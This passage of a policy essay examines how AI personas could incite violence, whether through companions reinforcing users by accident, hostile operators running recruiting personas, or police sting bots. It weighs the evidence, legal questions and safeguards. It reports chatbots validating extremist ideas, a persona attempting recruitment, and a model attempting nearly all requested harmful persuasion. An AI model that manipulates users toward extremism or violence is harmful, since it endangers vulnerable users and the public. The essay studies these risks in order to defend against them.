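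Letting some participants talk to another person before they answer would also be worthwhile. Milgram's volunteers mostly stopped when they saw others refuse, and the Russian callers tried to keep their targets from consulting anyone. If one conversation with a friend cancelled most of a companion's influence, the danger would be concentrated among people who have nobody to talk to.

To study grievances, researchers could recruit people in an ordinary dispute with a colleague or landlord and assign them either a current chatbot or a version designed to calm them. A week later, they could ask how angry the participants still were and whether they had sent a hostile message. Nobody would get a chatbot more inflammatory than one already on the market. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) provides a ready-made scale,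 from −2 (serious escalation) to +2 (serious calming), though the paper applies it to simulated users with AI judges.

Simulated targets could help researchers choose which conditions to test on people. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) has one AI agent try to influence another, then measures the second agent's answers, including its acceptance of violence. Such tests are inexpensive and put nobody at risk. But an AI agent has no job to lose, no fear of prison and no friends who might object, and those are probably among the main reasons most people who talk about violence never commit it.

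## The argument that AI personas could incite violence, premise by premise

AI personas could contribute to violence in at least three ways. A commercial companion could reinforce a user's violent ideas by accident, a hostile operator could run personas to incite attacks, and police could use personas to push suspects into crimes. A safeguard that works against one of these may not work against another. For example, a company can retrain a companion that encourages violence, but a hostile operator wants its personas to encourage it.

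### Accidental reinforcement

A company wants users to return to its AI companion and gains nothing if they attack someone. The danger is that the companion keeps agreeing with a user who is getting angrier. ISD analysed about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots to prompts on hateful and conspiratorial themes. Excluding Gab.ai's Arya, about one reply in 30 was high-risk. Companions did worse than general-purpose chatbots and were more likely to validate what the user said.

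The rate in ordinary use must be far lower, since ISD wrote its prompts to raise these themes. High-risk replies were also more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory than to call for violence. But the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 over a conversation, and the chatbots were not noticeably more careful with simulated users who were considering action than with those first encountering extremist ideas.

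*When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) mentions two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. They had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after talking extensively with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots amplified beliefs the two already held. This is also the most likely reading of the Chail case.

### Police personas

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police a product called Overwatch, which runs AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. According to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended subjects include suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters", and "radicalized" political activists.

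Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reports that Overwatch scans social media and other open channels for potential suspects, then adopts a persona. Its personas include a shy 14-year-old boy called Jason and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen.

404 Media reported in April 2025 that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of the previous summer. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, said his office had made none after six months and nearly half a million dollars, though it was following a lead in an arson case. Massive Blue would not say how many arrests it had contributed to. When a county supervisor asked for an explanation of the programme, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets".

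The lack of arrests suggests that Overwatch had not yet produced much that police could use. It is weak evidence of how the personas affected the people they talked to. But there is no report of an Overwatch persona encouraging violence, and the company markets the product for infiltrating criminal networks and gathering intelligence. This is far from enough evidence to treat Overwatch as an automated version of the Newburgh informant.

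If a police persona offered a lonely suspect affection in return for getting a weapon, courts would probably treat this as inducement by the police, even if no officer had told it to make the offer. In the Newburgh case, Hussain offered Cromitie far more money than the FBI had authorised, and the appeal judges still found that the government had induced the crime. An officer who deploys a persona without controlling what it offers is in much the same position as the FBI was with Hussain.

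A Canadian civil case supports the same conclusion. According to Jones Walker, an American law firm, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. The ruling does not bind American courts and concerned a simple consumer dispute, but police would face a similar difficulty if they blamed the persona.

Some legal rules depend on intention, which is harder to prove when neither the officer nor the company wanted the inducement. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person. This could help a defendant who has to show that somebody set out to persuade him. It would not settle how to divide responsibility between the police and Massive Blue if the suspect hurt someone.

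Criminal Legal News asks whether anyone could tamper with a police persona's message logs, whether detectives could leave messages out, and whether they would tell a court that an AI had generated the lead. Complete logs would make police personas easier to judge than human informants, because no conversation would go unrecorded, as five of Hussain's meetings did. The logs would also show how many people a persona had approached and how many had ignored it, which is the denominator missing from every study of stings. A court would also need the persona's instructions, since a transcript alone can't show whether an officer told the persona to apply pressure.

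Contacting many people could itself be a legal problem. A persona that sent offers to hundreds of people without grounds to suspect each of them would look like the "random virtue-testing" that Canadian law forbids. The US federal test has no such bar, and American objections have centred on free speech. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) discussed a company offering personas to police departments across the country. People may say less about politics if any sympathetic stranger online could be police software, even if no persona ever proposes a crime.

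### The hostile-operator argument

The case for worrying about a hostile operator rests on six premises:

1. Relationships move some people to act violently.
2. An AI persona can form such a relationship.
3. An operator can make the persona press for violence.
4. The persona can reach susceptible people in large numbers.
5. Those people can act without a handler's material help.
6. Nobody intervenes in time.

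An attack can follow only if the premises all hold for the same person at the same time. A persona could have a million devoted users and cause no attacks if none of them could be moved to violence. But the argument doesn't require most people to respond, so evidence that nearly everyone ignores such a persona would not refute it.

So far the scenario is hypothetical. Yeo says there is currently no evidence of the organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about "terrorist chatbots", meaning chatbots built to draw users into extremism. Subrahmanian quotes a warning that claims about AI and terrorism often rest more on speculative worst cases than on demonstrated use. That is a fair reason for caution, but criminals have already built chatbots for fraud and hacking, and Allen describes a Massachusetts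 man who made three explicit chatbots impersonating a woman he was stalking.

### Relationships and action

The clearest evidence that a relationship can move someone to violence is the Borås stabbing, in which a 14-year-old attacked a stranger to win a place in his group.

Attachment to one individual looks weaker. Abu-Rayyan argued against the attack Jannah wanted, and Cromitie did not prepare an attack despite months of friendship with Hussain. A lone companion can offer affection and approval, but not the status that the boy in Borås hoped to win among his peers. An operator could run several personas posing as a group, but nobody has tested whether that would work.

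The natural safeguard is a conversation with somebody else. Imams talked Samy Hamzeh out of terrorism, and most of Milgram's participants stopped once they saw others refuse. This safeguard takes few resources and doesn't depend on any company, but it fails if the target keeps the relationship secret or, like Elena Degtereva, no longer trusts the people who object.

### Forming the relationship

Many people already use AI for company. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University.

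These figures measure exposure, and most of the relationships are probably shallow. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people more often rated the quality of their AI companionship medium than either high or low. Almost half of the Australian users rated it high, but only 12% of the Polish users did.

Few of the young users are completely isolated. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used an AI companion, about four in five companion users (26 of every 33) would still have such a friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

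The four-week trials show that people can become attached to a chatbot, but nobody asked the participants to sacrifice anything for it. A persona that poses as a human might have more influence. Abu-Rayyan was soon planning a wedding with Ghaada, but she disappeared when he proposed a visit. An AI persona would also run out of excuses for never meeting.

Companies and regulators could weaken this premise by limiting the features that make a chatbot feel like a friend. Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would ban users under 18, which Allen calls blunt but welcome. The ban would not have applied to Chail, Gavalas or Soelberg, who were all adults. ISD wants regulators to impose stricter duties on any system that relies on emotional responsiveness, memory and long personal conversations, whatever its maker calls it. This seems sensible, since people treat general-purpose chatbots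 as companions too. But memory mattered little in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so rules about it may achieve less than rules about how the chatbot responds. None of these limits would apply to an operator who runs the persona independently.

### Making the persona press for violence

An operator would have little trouble finding a chatbot that promotes extremism. In ISD's tests, 162 of the chatbot Arya's 180 replies were high-risk, and Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all the harmful persuasion they requested. Jonathan Hall, the terrorism-law reviewer, tried a Character.AI persona described by its creator as a senior Islamic State commander. According to Allen, the persona tried to recruit Hall. Hall then made a persona of Osama bin Laden, which readily professed extremist beliefs. The creator of the commander persona seems to have meant it as satire or provocation,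 so building such a persona evidently doesn't take much commitment to the cause.

Promoting extremism is easier than pressing one person for weeks to act. A persona that gives way to the user, as Sarai did with Chail, would be a poor handler. Even Arya's replies seldom praised violence itself. Of the 332 harms ISD recorded in them, 103 were conspiracy theories, 26 involved paramilitary activity and only three were uncritical views of violence. No operator was directing Arya when it produced these replies, so a persona with explicit instructions could be considerably worse. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted with goals, which suggests that drifting off task is not a permanent obstacle.

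Better model behaviour is the obvious safeguard, and companies can achieve it. More than half of the mainstream chatbots in ISD's tests mostly challenged or redirected harmful ideas. Anthropic's Claude was the only one that consistently calmed conversations while recognising wider signs of radicalisation. The companies have since released newer models, so the rankings may have changed.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that general tests for extremist content don't account for how much language and symbols vary between groups such as jihadists and violent misogynists. They want developers to use separate safety tests for each type of extremist, with published results.

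This safeguard could prevent much accidental reinforcement by commercial companions. It would do less against an operator, who can pick the most compliant model. Subrahmanian expects terrorist groups to rely on commercial models and open-source tools, and a company has little control over an open-source model once people have downloaded it.

### Reaching susceptible people

Personal recruitment takes a lot of work. Yeo gives the example of Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria who recruited for Islamic State by building an informal following on Facebook and Telegram. Yeo worries that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with digital tools, could do this work with far more people than one man can. They could look for vulnerable people, contact them through invented personas and keep up a separate conversation with each.

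The difficult step is first contact. Someone who downloads a companion has chosen to talk to it, whereas an operator's persona has to approach strangers. Allen points out that until personas can do this at scale, users would have to seek out the chatbot themselves. He also doubts that an operation large enough to matter could survive takedowns by platforms and the authorities. Gallup's 33% measures exposure to commercial companions, so it is almost no use for estimating how many people a hostile operator could reach.

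The Russian callers kept reaching huge numbers of strangers despite public warnings, which is the best evidence that such reach is possible. But they employed people to make the calls and made money from nearly everyone they deceived. An operator who wants only violence would have to pay for all the conversations that don't lead to it. AI would make those conversations much cheaper, so cost is a weaker objection for AI personas than for human recruiters.

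Yeo proposes that governments ban AI agents from making unsolicited contact with people, and that platforms link each account to a human being. A ban would be hard to enforce against criminals, so its effect would depend almost entirely on the platforms. Linking accounts to real people would expose those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and people escaping violent partners. Because Yeo would ban even benign outreach, the ban would apply to Overwatch unless lawmakers exempted the police.

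Sharing information between companies is less intrusive. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend regular channels for AI labs and social media platforms to warn each other. GIFCT, a counterterrorism body whose members are technology companies, set up a group for this in early 2026. A platform might notice hundreds of similar accounts befriending strangers, while the lab whose model writes the messages might notice the instructions used to generate them. But niche websites are unlikely to take part, and an operator running a private copy of a model would leave no trace at a lab.

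### Acting without material help

Some attacks need almost no material help from a handler. Both Swedish boys used knives, and several of the people Islamic State's planners directed also used knives. A persona could therefore contribute to a simple attack with words alone.

For most targets, though, the help a persona can't give would matter a great deal. Nuttall and Korody made no progress until Officer A gave them practical help, Cromitie held back until he needed the money, and Milgram's participants obeyed far less often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. A persona can't drive anyone to the site of an attack or wait outside to make sure they go in.

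A handler doesn't have to be physically present to pay or threaten someone. Russian recruiters paid saboteurs they had never met, and members of 764 blackmail children in other countries. An operator with money or compromising material could use a persona to deliver an offer or a threat. But payments would leave traces and add a cost for each target. Any resulting attack would also be evidence of the effect of bribery or blackmail more than of the persona's persuasiveness.

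The persona's main advantage is that persistence takes it almost no effort. Norris's point that a real recruiter would have given up on Cromitie is convincing about humans, who have limited time, but an automated persona could keep messaging a thousand people like him for a year. It would still be in contact when one of them lost his job or his marriage ended. Since most persuasion wears off within months, reaching someone at such a moment may matter more than any argument the persona makes.

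However persistent a persona is, the target must still do everything else, and the evidence suggests that most targets would stall. An operator could get a few attacks this way only by approaching a very large number of people, or by finding the few who already want to hurt someone and have what they need. Refusing to help with weapons and planning is a useful safeguard because it leaves those obstacles in place, though it helps least against simple attacks, such as one with a kitchen knife.

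### Intervening in time

Many of the people who might notice a problem can't see a private conversation. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate: "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one". But the company that runs a chatbot can often read the conversation. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected the danger months ahead, and the failure came afterwards.

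Detecting escalation means looking at whole conversations, because a filter that checks one message at a time could pass every message in a conversation that was getting steadily worse. ISD found that chatbots tended to keep the response style they had adopted earlier, and that many replies mixed a correction with some sympathy for the harmful idea.

ISD wants companies to go beyond refusing requests and closing accounts by referring worrying users to support before harm is imminent and reporting the most serious cases under clear rules. An automatic message is probably much less effective than a conversation with someone like Hamzeh's imams. Google says Gemini gave Gavalas hotline referrals, but he still died.

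Who receives the referral matters. Thomas Carrick's parents asked the police for help, and their son became the target of a sting. If a company sends a troubled teenager's messages to the police, the same could, in a bad case, happen to that teenager. Referrals to health or youth services avoid some of this risk, though those services may be less able to act if the danger is immediate.

### Objections to monitoring

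Attackers are so rare that even accurate monitoring software would mostly flag people who would not attack anyone. In an invented example, a company scans 100 million users, of whom 100 will attack someone this year. Its software flags 90% of the future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is a future attacker. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who were not going to attack anyone this year.

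Some of those people would have been confiding thoughts that frightened them. If they learn that a chatbot may report them, they may stop talking about these thoughts or move to a service with no safeguards, and either could increase the risk. Monitoring could also fall unevenly on different groups. Software that screens for radical opinions could repeat, on a much larger scale, the FBI's treatment of Muslims after 2001.

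A company can limit the damage by looking for statements of intent instead of opinions, deleting the records of false alarms and publishing how often it contacts the police. ISD's proposal for regular checks of anonymised conversations is easier to defend because its purpose is to find faults in the chatbot. Such checks would help against accidental reinforcement but would catch few individual attackers. Scrutinising a person is much more intrusive than checking a product, so the two kinds of monitoring need separate rules.

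### Provider duties

Current law only partly covers these risks. According to ISD, Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, so many standalone chatbots fell outside it in July 2026. The government had declined to support amendments to give chatbot providers specific duties, and was considering bringing chatbots under the Act instead.

The European Union has two relevant laws. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not clearly cover private conversations with a standalone chatbot. The AI Act puts most conversational applications in lower-risk categories, where the main duty is transparency, and places separate obligations on providers of general-purpose models. Neither law clearly covers harm that builds up over a long conversation.

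Lawsuits and prosecutions could fill some of the gap. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* suggests treating a chatbot as an agent of the company that provides it. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI goes further. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Man, 2026) says the investigation raises the question of whether developers should be held responsible for a chatbot's part in a crime. If courts accepted either idea, companies would have a stronger incentive to fix their models. A plaintiff would normally still have to show that the chatbot made a difference, which is hard if the user was already planning violence.

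Hall has suggested a new offence, aimed at hostile operators, of making or supplying a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred" on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. It would apply to someone who builds a terrorist chatbot, but not to a company whose companion chatbot goes wrong by accident. It would be hard to apply to jokes. Allen found a Character.AI persona, apparently based on the Christchurch attacker, that produced nonsense about thermal cameras, and a prosecutor would have to prove what its creator intended. An operator in a hostile state could also ignore the law.

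### A tiny rate and a large population

A persona that leaves almost everyone unaffected could still cause several attacks a year if enough people talk to it. Let $N$ be the number of people who use the persona, $e$ the share who end up in long conversations that encourage violence, and $d$ the average increase in their chance of attacking someone, which is $p_1 - p_0$ in the earlier notation. Then:

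$$\text{added acts} = N \times e \times d$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a companion has 100 million users, one in 10,000 has such conversations, and these raise each person's chance of committing an attack within a year by one in 1,000. Then 10,000 people have the conversations and the companion adds ten attacks a year, or one for every ten million users.

In this formula, doubling any input doubles the result, so the input we know least about adds the most uncertainty to the result. In the table, we change one input at a time and keep the others at their middle values.

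| Input (all invented) | Low | Middle | High | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ($N$) | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | 5 to 20 |
| Share in conversations that encourage violence ($e$) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Increase in the chance of an attack ($d$) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 to 100 |

The ranges are guesses, but their relative widths are realistic. A company knows how many users it has and could estimate $e$ by sampling conversations, but nobody has measured $d$ for violence. With these inputs, the uncertainty about $d$ alone means the expected number of attacks could be anywhere from one a century to a hundred a year.

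The average also includes people with very different risks. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 already want to hurt someone, and the companion raises each one's risk of committing an attack by one in 20. For each of the other 9,900, it raises the risk by only one in 100,000. We would expect five added attacks from the first group and about 0.1 from everyone else. Safeguards for the few users who voice a real intention to hurt someone would then prevent far more violence than making the companion slightly less agreeable to everybody.

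A commercial companion may also prevent attacks. If it calmed a million angry users and lowered each one's yearly risk of committing an attack by one in 100,000, it would prevent ten attacks a year, offsetting the ten in the main example.

A hostile operator's persona would have no such benefit to offset the harm, but it would probably start with far fewer people. If an operator contacted a million strangers and one in 1,000 kept talking for weeks, the same $d$ of one in 1,000 would give one added attack. If platforms removed nine-tenths of the operator's accounts before anyone replied, the expected number of added attacks would fall to 0.1. An operator who could find people already intent on violence might need only a few hundred conversations to add one attack, so a safeguard that only limits mass messaging would not stop the most dangerous operators.
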